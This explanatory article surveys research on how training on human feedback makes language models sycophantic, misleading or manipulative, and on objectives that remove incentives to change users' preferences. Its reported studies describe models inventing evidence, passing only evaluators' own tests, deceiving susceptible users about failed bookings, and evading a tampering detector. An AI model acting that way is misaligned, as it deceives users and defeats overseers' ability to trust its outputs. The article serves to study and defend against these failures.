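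The other two successes came from an example in which an agent installs the NumPy package. The log shows no output if the installation succeeds, unless the agent turns on detailed logging, which the rater dislikes. Ordinary RLHF teaches the agent to produce the detailed log if she is too suspicious of missing output, and to skip the installation if she is too trusting. The correct model fixes the inference here because no other set of values that fits her answers can be built from rewards for individual states.

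Modelling what raters see works if all the reward functions that fit the feedback assign the same totals, up to an added constant. A small error in the model of raters' beliefs then causes only a small error in the result. But the designer still has to know what each rater believes when she sees a blank log, and raters probably have no beliefs about most of what a complex system does in the background.

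### Errors that raters miss

Raters who are short of time may also miss something in plain view. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes such mistakes more common. The instructions, data and rewards used in the study did not encourage the models to mislead anyone.

One model, with 7 billion parameters, read passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), chose between two answers to a question about each passage, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a reward model fitted to people's judgments of such arguments, and another with one fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare replies from two models. A second model of the same size wrote programs. In a pilot study, people had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the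 researchers rewarded this model when its program passed the two simplest tests.

The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python, and gave them 250 questions from each task. The readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and the students had ten minutes to judge a program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

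| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Judgments that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

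People approved more outputs after RLHF, but the outputs were hardly more accurate. In the first row, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time. They put in at least as much effort as before, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs. The effect was also widespread, with between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, making more mistakes after RLHF.

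The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, picked out passages that supported the wrong answer, and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. Its incorrect programs often passed all of those tests. In one example, its program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program, but only the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote.

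When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, accuracy improved, and the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. The percentages may not carry over to other conditions, because the models were small and are now old. On the passages, the readers also did little better than chance even before RLHF, so the harm occurred where people were already struggling to judge the work.

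### Singling out susceptible users

A system usually has little information about the individual raters a developer hires, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Users, however, reveal a good deal about themselves. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, investigated what a model would do with this information if developers trained it directly on users' ratings.

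The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training and behaved well in almost all the test conversations. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, which were instructed to give feedback that a harmful reply could exploit. The researchers then trained the model to repeat conversations that got an especially positive rating and avoid those that got an especially negative one. The conversations started from 128,000 situations of four kinds.

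Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model learned to encourage users who wanted support for drug use, violence or theft. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. When users were unsure about doing something harmful, it left out the drawbacks. In political conversations, it came to agree strongly with even the most extreme views.

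In the therapy conversations, the researchers then had only some users give exploitable feedback, while the rest gave sensible feedback. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to recognise them and behaved harmfully only with them. To see why, suppose a harmful reply raises the score by 0.5 with a susceptible user and lowers it by 0.5 with anyone else. Giving it to everyone would change the average score by 0.02 × 0.5 − 0.98 × 0.5 = −0.48. Giving it only to the susceptible 2% would raise the average by 0.01, so the model can score higher by using any difference that distinguishes the two groups. In the main experiment, the user descriptions hinted at gullibility or dependence on the chatbot, but the result did not depend on those hints.

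Two safeguards worked poorly. The researchers mixed in data from standard safety training, but this did little to stop the harmful behaviour even when it made up 75% of the data. They also used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge conversations and remove harmful ones before training. None of the four versions of this filter was clearly best. In the booking task, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded after filtering, but learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

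Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also missed the problem. The models' scores often did not change after training, including when 2% of users were exploitable. Adding safety data improved some models' scores without improving their behavior with exploitable users.

The study's main weakness is that it involved no real users. The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users exploitable, and they admit that the conversations about whether to do something harmful were unrealistic. The experiments therefore do not show how many real users would reward such behaviour, but they do show that developers cannot dismiss the danger even if few would. Similar behaviour appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

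### Agreement as a route to approval

The simplest way to please a rater is to agree with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that five AI assistants consistently did this on four kinds of writing task. In existing preference data, people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views. People and reward models sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic reply above a correct one, and training against a reward model sometimes made replies less truthful.

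*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that it was often unclear from earlier studies whether the learned reward, the optimisation algorithm or both caused sycophancy, which left open how much of it came from ratings. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined 13 versions of openly available models, covering every available stage of training. Giving up a stated answer when a user objected was largely absent from models that had only learned to predict text, but present in every model with further training. When the user suggested a different answer, most of these further-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

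This places the origin of the behaviour after the first stage of training, but it does not show that ratings are the only cause. The later stages also include supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example replies. A model could learn from those examples alone to back down.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, then withdrew it because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The first of OpenAI's two accounts of what happened, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

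The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reported that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. This was the company's own early assessment, and it did not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

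Automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the positive results. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal, so if the model had learned to win approval, the trial would make it look like an improvement.

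OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it had decided that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It committed to treating problems with personality, reliability and honesty as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good and the evidence is only qualitative. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. In its first account, it had said it would change how it collected feedback to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

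### Effects on users' judgement

Sycophancy can distort feedback more deeply if it changes what users believe, because they may then sincerely approve of bad advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was at fault. The models told users they were not at fault in 51% of cases where the forum had decided they were.

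Two experiments compared sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI replies. In the first, 804 people read a reply about an invented conflict. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. On a seven-point scale, people who saw sycophantic replies rated themselves as more in the right, by about 2 points in the first experiment and 1 point in the second. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 1.45 points in the first and 0.49 in the second. Yet they rated the quality of the replies 9% higher and were more willing to use the same AI again.

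Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a different result with 1,500 people and 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning, then decided with or without talking to a chatbot first. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. But on average it moved people away from that leaning, and brought the decisions of people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers who forecast the outcome, 82% expected the opposite.

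The two studies are compatible because they made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared two kinds of AI advice, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared AI advice with none. Even a sycophantic adviser may mention something a person had not considered. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, the chatbot made people more accurate on tasks with a correct answer, but much of its moderating effect disappeared when they made it more sycophantic. Sycophancy made the advice worse, but not worse than no advice. AI advice may help less in personal conflicts, because the AI gets only one side of the story and the user has more at stake in being right.

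*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how even a rational user could become overconfident. Suppose someone has a guess about the rule behind a series of numbers and asks an AI for more examples. A sycophantic AI picks examples to fit the guess instead of the true rule. If the user treats these examples as ordinary evidence, each one raises their confidence without bringing them closer to the truth. In an experiment, 105 people using a GPT model with its default behaviour became 5.4 points more confident on average between the first and third rounds. Like a learner that takes ratings at face value, these users fail to allow for their own influence on the evidence.

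Ratings from real use also suggest that users do not reliably penalise harmful influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions got a higher share of positive ratings than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that a conversation had actually distorted someone's value judgements or actions. It was still above average when there were signs of a distorted view of reality, perhaps because people don't know that their false beliefs are false. The ratings covered whole conversations, so they don't show how the same users would have rated a different reply.

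### How much sycophancy do people want?

If people always rated a more sycophantic assistant higher, training on their ratings would make models more and more sycophantic. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested this with GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. They instructed it to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, or left its behaviour unchanged. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the unchanged version 60% and the strongly sycophantic version 9%. All four versions did about equally well on questions without such pressure, so the instructions had not changed the model's ability to answer correctly.

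Separate groups of 200 and 198 people used these versions to discuss policy or get feedback on emails. People who discussed policy rated the objective version lower for respect and satisfaction than each of the others, but did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the unchanged model. The objective version's average satisfaction score was 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the unchanged model. Which version people used had no detectable effect on how often they changed their opinions or how good their final emails were. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that the objective version's tone may have lowered its ratings, and that they measured accuracy and approval in different tasks.

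In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. On average, approval may peak near the level of sycophancy that models already have. This would fit their comparison of 54 other models from eight companies, which showed no clear rise in sycophancy over time. But tastes vary, and some people may want much more agreement than average. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), which followed people over weeks of use, most participants chose a sycophantic AI over more balanced ones. They chose it because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood, not because its advice was better.

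Current models remain sycophantic, though developers report some progress. Without special instructions, GPT-5.4-mini agreed with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time on three sets of two-choice questions, where a neutral model would agree about half the time. When Naveed and Fain described the same conflict to it from each side, in 25% of cases it told both people that they were not at fault. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but it was assessing its own model. These results don't show how GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, behaves when users push back.

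### Learned influence and intent

*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker et al., 2025) traces the word "sycophancy" to ancient Greece and notes that it implies a person who is insincere for personal gain. A model that agrees too often may have no such motive. If agreeable replies scored well in training, the model will produce them whether or not anything in the network represents a rater or a score.

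In the experiment with 2% exploitable users, the model behaved differently depending on the information it had about each user, which is evidence of more than a general habit. But the model may only have learned to associate certain cues with certain replies. Evidence of intent would have to show that the model chose a reply because it expected that reply to change someone's beliefs or rating.

Williams and colleagues let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. With exploitable users, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for them, and quite often wrote that it was willing to manipulate or deceive them for their own benefit. In rare cases, it stated harmful motives without claiming to help the user. However, a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produces its reply. The researchers suspect that training taught the model to find justifications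 for whatever earned a high score, even though it had not written out its reasoning during training.

Wen and colleagues also tried a detection method based on a model's internal activity. The method works almost perfectly on a model that developers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a certain trigger, but it did little better than chance at identifying incorrect programs from the team's own RLHF-trained programming model. Misleading behaviour that arises by accident may therefore leave different traces in a model's internal activity than behaviour trained in deliberately.

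Some recent models consider in their written reasoning how they will be graded or rewarded, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls "verbalized metagaming". This is closer to the planning agents of the 2016 debate, which predicted how their actions would affect people's answers. It does not prove an intent to mislead, since a model may consider how it will be graded and then simply answer the question well. But a model that can predict what its graders will miss does not need trial and error to find their weaknesses.

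## What should a learner aim at if it can change what people want?

When flattery leads a user to rate a bad reply highly, the rating is a mistake, and a better response model could in principle correct for it. But a system may also change people until their approval is sincere. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. Suppose the assistant learned in training that soothing users' worries about their health leaves them more satisfied than continuing to urge them to eat well. It soothes Alice, she goes on eating badly, and she ends up sincerely satisfied. Her final rating is honest and accurate, but the Alice who made the first request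 might be horrified by the outcome.

No response model can settle this case, because both of Alice's requests were truthful. Somebody has to say which Alice the assistant should serve.

### Putting preferences into the state

The standard model of sequential decisions, the Markov decision process (MDP), has states, actions, probabilities for what each action leads to, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend it to a Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, in which the person's reward parameter θ changes along with the state of the world. The model specifies

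P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

which is the probability that action a, taken in state s with a person whose parameter is θ, leads to state s′ and parameter θ′. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′). This function can score any event, including one that happens while the person has a different θ, so an earlier and a later self can judge the same event differently. Here θ covers everything that affects the person's evaluations, including beliefs and moods. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system already knows all the reward functions and how they change, so none of the difficulties below come from ignorance.

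In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He becomes a conspiracy theorist as soon as he sees them, and he changes back after being left alone for one step.

| Who is judging | Showing Bob conspiracy theories | Leaving him alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as a sceptic | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Over three steps, the sceptic gives a score of 30 to a system that always leaves him alone and −300 to one that always shows him the theories. The conspiracy theorist gives the same two systems −300 and 300. No policy is best by both standards, and Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous.

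### Eight possible aims

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each of which specifies the selves whose judgements count. The table shows the result for Bob over three steps if he starts as a sceptic.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What happens to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self he has at each step | The system converts him |
| Final reward | The self he has at the end | The system converts him |
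| Initial reward | The self he had at the start | The system leaves him alone |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves he would have had if the system did nothing | The system leaves him alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | The self he has at each step, but the system may not alter how his preferences develop | The system leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | His present self, looking one step ahead | The system leaves him alone |
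| Privileged reward | One self that the designer picks | It depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | Every self he could have, each with a veto | The system leaves him alone |

Real-time reward can favor changing a person, even though it sounds fair because each self judges the moments it lives through. Converting Bob gives a reward of −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, so the total over three steps is 100, compared with 30 for leaving him alone. Over two steps the total is 0, compared with 20. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two selves, deterministic outcomes and an irreversible change. If the person's average reward per step can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, every optimal policy makes the change when the period is long enough.

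This objective also adds up scores from different selves as if they were on the same scale. Suppose one self gives 5 to inaction and 0 to influence, and the other gives 25 and 20. Both prefer inaction. But influencing the person for two steps and stopping at the third earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, while doing nothing earns 15, so the system acts against the wishes of both. The critic of Armstrong's *Heroin model* raised the same problem of scale. Expecting the sceptical Bob to score his conversion at −1,000 if he really minded wouldn't solve it, because the converted Bob could raise his own scores in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop.

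Final reward is based on the idea that people judge better in hindsight. It gives the system even more freedom, because the objections of earlier selves don't count. A single step is enough to make converting Bob worthwhile, since the converted Bob rates the conversion at 100, while an unconverted Bob rates inaction at only 10.

Initial reward seems to remove the incentive to change what people want, because their later preferences don't count toward the score. Everitt and colleagues relied on this in their design for an agent that plans as though its current reward function will control all its later actions. But if Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the system will keep him one, and if he lost interest, it would draw him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Learning his preferences again later may not help, because by then he will ask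 for more of the same.

The objective can even push people away from their initial preferences. In another example, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so he drinks one and gets a reward of −1. The system can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three units and drinks two. Charlie would originally have scored this outcome 0, the best possible score, but now that he is anxious, he scores it −5.

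Looking only one step ahead protects Bob while he is a sceptic, but it doesn't prevent influence that is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click now and makes users lose trust in the recommendations later, and only a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon also gives a system time to find strategies such as building up an addiction, so no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

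Constrained real-time reward forbids any influence on people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues define influence as any departure from how a person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing, whether or not the system aims at it. A useful system can hardly avoid influence in this sense, and in most of their examples the constraint only allows the system to do nothing.

ParetoUD is meant to allow influence that every self the person could have would welcome. A policy passes if each of these selves rates it at least as highly as inaction. From the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career.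 Carroll and colleagues relate the rule to a test by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who holds that a nudge is acceptable if the person approves of it both before and after.

Inaction always passes this test, and often nothing else does. The rule also gives a veto to selves who would exist only if the system misbehaved. If sceptical Bob would like help checking facts but the conspiracy theorist he could become would hate it, the system may not offer it, even if it would never show him a conspiracy theory. An outcome can also be troubling when all the selves agree. ParetoUD permits frightening Charlie because he would rather drink two units of water than one, whether he wants two, three or four. Carroll and colleagues mark that outcome as hard to assess.

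### Preferences that would have developed anyway

Natural shifts reward is a compromise between freezing people's preferences and letting the system shape them. It scores each event by the preferences the person would probably have had at that time without the system:

Σ over steps t, Σ over θ: P(θ at step t | inaction) × R_θ(event at step t)

An earlier study by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), used the same idea with simulated users. The researchers inferred each user's preferences from their history, assuming that people make Boltzmann choices, and learned how preferences change in response to recommendations. Learning this requires different users' preferences to change in the same way, so that what happened to one user is evidence about another. The resulting model can predict how someone's preferences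 would develop under a recommender that nobody has deployed and under a neutral one, so that the recommender can be penalised for the difference.

The researchers scored recommendations by three sets of preferences, using random recommendations as the neutral case. These are the results for recommenders that trained on the learned model of users:

| Preferences used to score the recommendations | No penalty | Penalty |
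|---|---|---|
| Those the users had by then | 6.40 | 5.48 |
| Those they started with | −1.24 | 5.61 |
| Those they would have had under random recommendations | −1.83 | 4.43 |
| Sum | 3.36 | 15.52 |

Without the penalty, users liked the recommendations only because the recommender had changed their preferences. By their original preferences, the recommendations had slightly negative value. The gap between the sums is unsurprising, since two of the three scores measure what the penalty is supposed to protect. The first row is more informative, because the penalty reduced the satisfaction users felt at the time by only about 14%. The sums were similar, at 6.33 and 16.05, when the recommenders trained on the true dynamics instead of the learned model.

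A designer with real users would not have the true scores, and the learned model overestimated the score of the recommender without a penalty, at 1.48 instead of −1.83 (third row). The model still ranked the two recommenders correctly, but with an error that large, someone checking only one system could miss a harmful shift.

Scoring by natural preferences can also fail to protect people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. Left alone, he keeps the ambition and never acts on it. Because his natural preferences favour poetry, the system makes him a poet, and he then rates his life −10 at every step. The objective also does not reward helping people develop better preferences than they would have reached alone, which is much of the point of a tutor or a therapist.

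Designers also have to decide what "without the system" means, much as they have to choose a default policy in counterfactual learning. Random recommendations are easy to simulate, but no one's tastes have ever developed under them. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the inactive choice, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

### What existing methods aim at

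Designers who assume fixed preferences still choose among these selves, usually without noticing. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning is rewarded for clicks, and each click reflects what the user wants at that moment, so Carroll and colleagues match this approach to optimising real-time reward. Learning a reward function first and then maximising it for a long time resembles optimising initial reward. So does inverse reinforcement learning, if giving the demonstrations doesn't change the demonstrator.

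RLHF is harder to classify. A rater judges a reply after reading it, when it has already influenced her. If each word counts as a step, RLHF maximises final reward, and flattery or false confidence can raise that reward by turning the rater into someone who approves. If the whole reply counts as one step, RLHF is myopic. Training an assistant to maximise its total rating over a conversation, with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after every turn, would be closer to maximising real-time reward. With a single rating at the end of the conversation, the assistant would be maximising final reward again.

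These matches depend on strong assumptions. What the system observes must reveal the person's current θ, different people's preferences must change in the same way, and the training data must cover the situations that matter. When these conditions fail, the learned reward function mixes judgements from different people and from the same person at different times. Carroll and colleagues argue that such an arbitrary mixture would be unlikely to weigh these judgements correctly and would still reward influence. Their argument seems plausible but is informal. It also concerns optimal policies, and a trained system may never learn to exert the influence that its objective rewards.

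### Who decides which changes are acceptable?

Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she assigns a nudge a reward of −100. Once she has energy, she assigns it 100 and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people who would protect Bob from the conspiracy theories would let the trainer nudge Diana. Yet any formula that uses only the rewards and probabilities must give the same answer in both cases, so the reason for treating them differently has to come from outside the model.

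An ideal self might supply that reason. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, an idea he called coherent extrapolated volition. In the terms used here, this is a privileged reward. But nobody can reach that state and report back, so someone else has to say what the ideal Diana would think of the nudge.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reject the search for the right preferences to satisfy. They point to evidence that preferences change, and that people partly construct them through interaction, and conclude that designers should govern how a system affects this process. They divide preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. The system still tries to improve the person's well-being, which it can only estimate, but five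 constraints limit how it may do so:

- It must keep conflict between the layers low.
- The person must endorse the course of events when looking back on it.
- It may move their preferences only so far from a baseline.
- It must not make the factual beliefs behind their preferences less accurate.
- The less certain it is about what they want, the more it should keep their options open.

Several of these constraints are weaker than they look. An assistant could end the conflict between Alice's cravings and her concern for her health by talking her out of the concern. Bob would endorse his conversion in retrospect, just as he does under final reward. The rule about beliefs would protect him if the theories are false, but not Diana or Derek, who may have all their facts right.

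The limit on influence has a flaw in its mathematics. Kanwal and Tran define the system's influence at time t as

distance(expected θ at time t under the system, expected θ at time t under the baseline)

and they limit both this distance and its sum over time. Suppose θ is a political opinion between −1 and 1 that would stay at 0 under the baseline. A system that pushes people to one extreme or the other at random leaves the expected opinion at 0, so by this measure it has no influence at all. Armstrong's robot that rewires people at random exploited the same weakness in his equality for expected values. Comparing the whole range of likely opinions, instead of the averages, would fix this. Kanwal and Tran also intend the limit at each step to control how fast preferences move, but it limits how far they may ever get from the baseline, so a tutor who changed a student's interests gradually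 over ten years could break it.

Whoever chooses the baseline and the limits decides which changes are acceptable. Kanwal and Tran say the baseline might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. They leave these choices open and call them modelling decisions that carry normative commitments. The framework therefore doesn't answer the question about Diana, but designers who use it have to write down an answer that others can dispute.

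*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems follow norms suited to their social role, negotiated by the people affected. Considering a system's role can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, which the scores alone can't do. People hire a trainer partly to push them when they don't feel like exercising, but they don't ask a news feed to change their view of the world. A system that follows the norms of its role doesn't have to weigh the scores a person gives before their wants change against the scores they give afterward.

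This answer works best for roles that people already understand. A general assistant may act as a tutor, a friend and a shop within one conversation, and how it should respond to Alice depends on which role it is in. A dietitian should probably remind her of her first request, while a waiter should bring the food. The company that builds the assistant usually defines its role, and Carroll and colleagues warn that companies often have economic incentives that conflict with users' well-being. Negotiation would help only if users had some power in it. Even so, professions and regulators have experience writing norms for roles, but not defining a distance between preference states.

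### Fixed preferences as a convenience

Designers can still use fixed reward functions when people's preferences change. Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has chosen an objective, an ordinary MDP with one fixed reward function can express it. The state includes the whole history, and all the reward comes at the end, according to the chosen objective. Designers can therefore keep using standard planning and learning methods. But the fixed function represents their decision about which of the person's selves count, rather than a discovery about what the person wants.

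Many apparent changes in preferences can also be modelled without changing θ, such as those that occur while someone is still learning how the world works. Carroll and colleagues think models should generally treat beliefs and temporary states such as hunger separately from preferences, although current reward-learning methods tend to conflate them.

Many systems also change what people want too little to matter. A program that translates a letter is unlikely to alter what its user wants from a translation. Kanwal and Tran accept that simple models may be adequate when influence is limited and brief, and propose stricter requirements for systems that persist, personalise or have a large influence. This division is sensible, and it would let developers keep assuming fixed preferences for a great deal of software.

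However, designers can misjudge whether a system has an incentive to change users' tastes. In 2016, YouTube chose each recommendation by its predicted effect on how long the user would watch in that session. Such a system can learn to influence users over the long term, even though it seems short-sighted, if a company repeatedly deploys it, collects data on what users did next and retrains it. Each round improves the policy in the same way as a step of reinforcement learning. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, the process converges on the policy that is best for the long-term measure, including whatever influence on users that policy requires.

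## Which changes to training or to feedback collection help?

Even after developers decide which of a person's judgements should count, they still have to train the system on feedback from people it can influence. Some fixes change the training algorithm so that the system gets no reward for influencing people's reports or preferences. Others change what raters see before they answer, how they answer, or how the algorithm combines their answers.

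### Asking about an action the agent did not take

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent is scored on the action it takes, so an action that inflates its own score is more likely to be repeated. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) separates the action taken from the action scored. The agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one, and asks its supervisor to score the other. The algorithm learns only from that score. The score expresses approval, the supervisor's judgement of how good the action would be in the long run, so the agent can maximise it one step at a time.

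Suppose an assistant can answer a question, which deserves a score of 1, or press a hidden button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the supervisor's next score. It currently does each half the time. With ordinary scoring, answering earns 1 and pressing the button earns 10, so training favours the button. With decoupled scoring, the assistant chooses which action to take independently of which action it asks the supervisor to score, so it presses the button half the time whichever action is being scored. This adds 5 to both scores on average, giving 6 for answering and 5 for the button, so training favours answering.

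The general proof works the same way. If the distortion adds the same amount to the score of every action the agent might have asked about, it cancels out of the expected update, even if the supervisor doesn't notice the tampering.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between the two blocks in a pair encodes the agent's feedback, so the agent can change that feedback by moving a block. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

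| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from maximising approval one step at a time. An agent that did this still moved blocks it came across, but did not seek them out. Decoupling reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering. In a second version of the algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. A tampering detector had caught every case by an earlier agent, but an agent trained against the detector learned to move the two blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

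In these experiments, a program trained on the true rewards supplied the approval, and the agents took roughly 100 million steps. Real supervisors would have to judge actions they never see carried out. The proof also fails for what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the score only when the supervisor is judging that same action. A flattering reply is one of these, because a rater cannot score it without reading it. Decoupling is more useful against influence that affects every score, such as a cheerful opening that makes a user rate whichever reply she judges next more generously.

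### Leaving out reward gained by changing people

An agent can also gain by changing the preferences behind the reports. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, describe part of the world as "delicate" if designers cannot easily say what it should be like and an agent could easily do harm by changing it on purpose. Their examples include people's preferences and political beliefs. They score an action by the reward it would bring if the delicate part developed as it would have under some default action:

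score(a) = expected reward from action a, with Z as it would have been under the default action

Z stands for the delicate part. The agent gets full credit for every effect of its action that does not pass through Z.

In one example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. It earns 1 by taking the long path and 10 by taking the short one, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river to get past. If the designer treats the person's position as delicate and holds it fixed in the reward calculation, pushing them gains nothing because the short path still counts as blocked, so the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent will use the short path.

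This method differs from a penalty on preference shifts because the agent neither gains nor loses when preferences change. If the default were to leave Bob alone, the method would score a conspiracy theory at −100, as the sceptic does, so the agent would gain nothing by converting him. Farquhar and colleagues treat decoupled approval and counterfactual learning as special cases of this idea.

They also tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users become more interested in the topics they see, and those who click on articles use the service more. Scoring the recommenders by users' initial preferences, or by the preferences users would have developed under random recommendations, slowed but did not stop the drift in preferences, and did not noticeably reduce accuracy. This scoring added less than 15% to the training time. Even random recommendations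 caused some drift.

The method removes the incentive to change people, but accurate recommendations still change them by showing them more of the same topics. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate part to be "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm, though proving stability is an open problem. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people already face influences from many directions, but they also describe a user who would be radicalised by the content that interests them most.

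Designers also need a causal model of the delicate part. Beyond a single step, they cannot estimate these scores from experiments alone, because nobody observes the same person under both the real action and the default one. A simulator can supply the missing case if its assumptions hold. Simulation is feasible for ten types of simulated user, but for a general assistant, designers would have to predict how someone's opinions would have developed if that person had not spent months talking to it.

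### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

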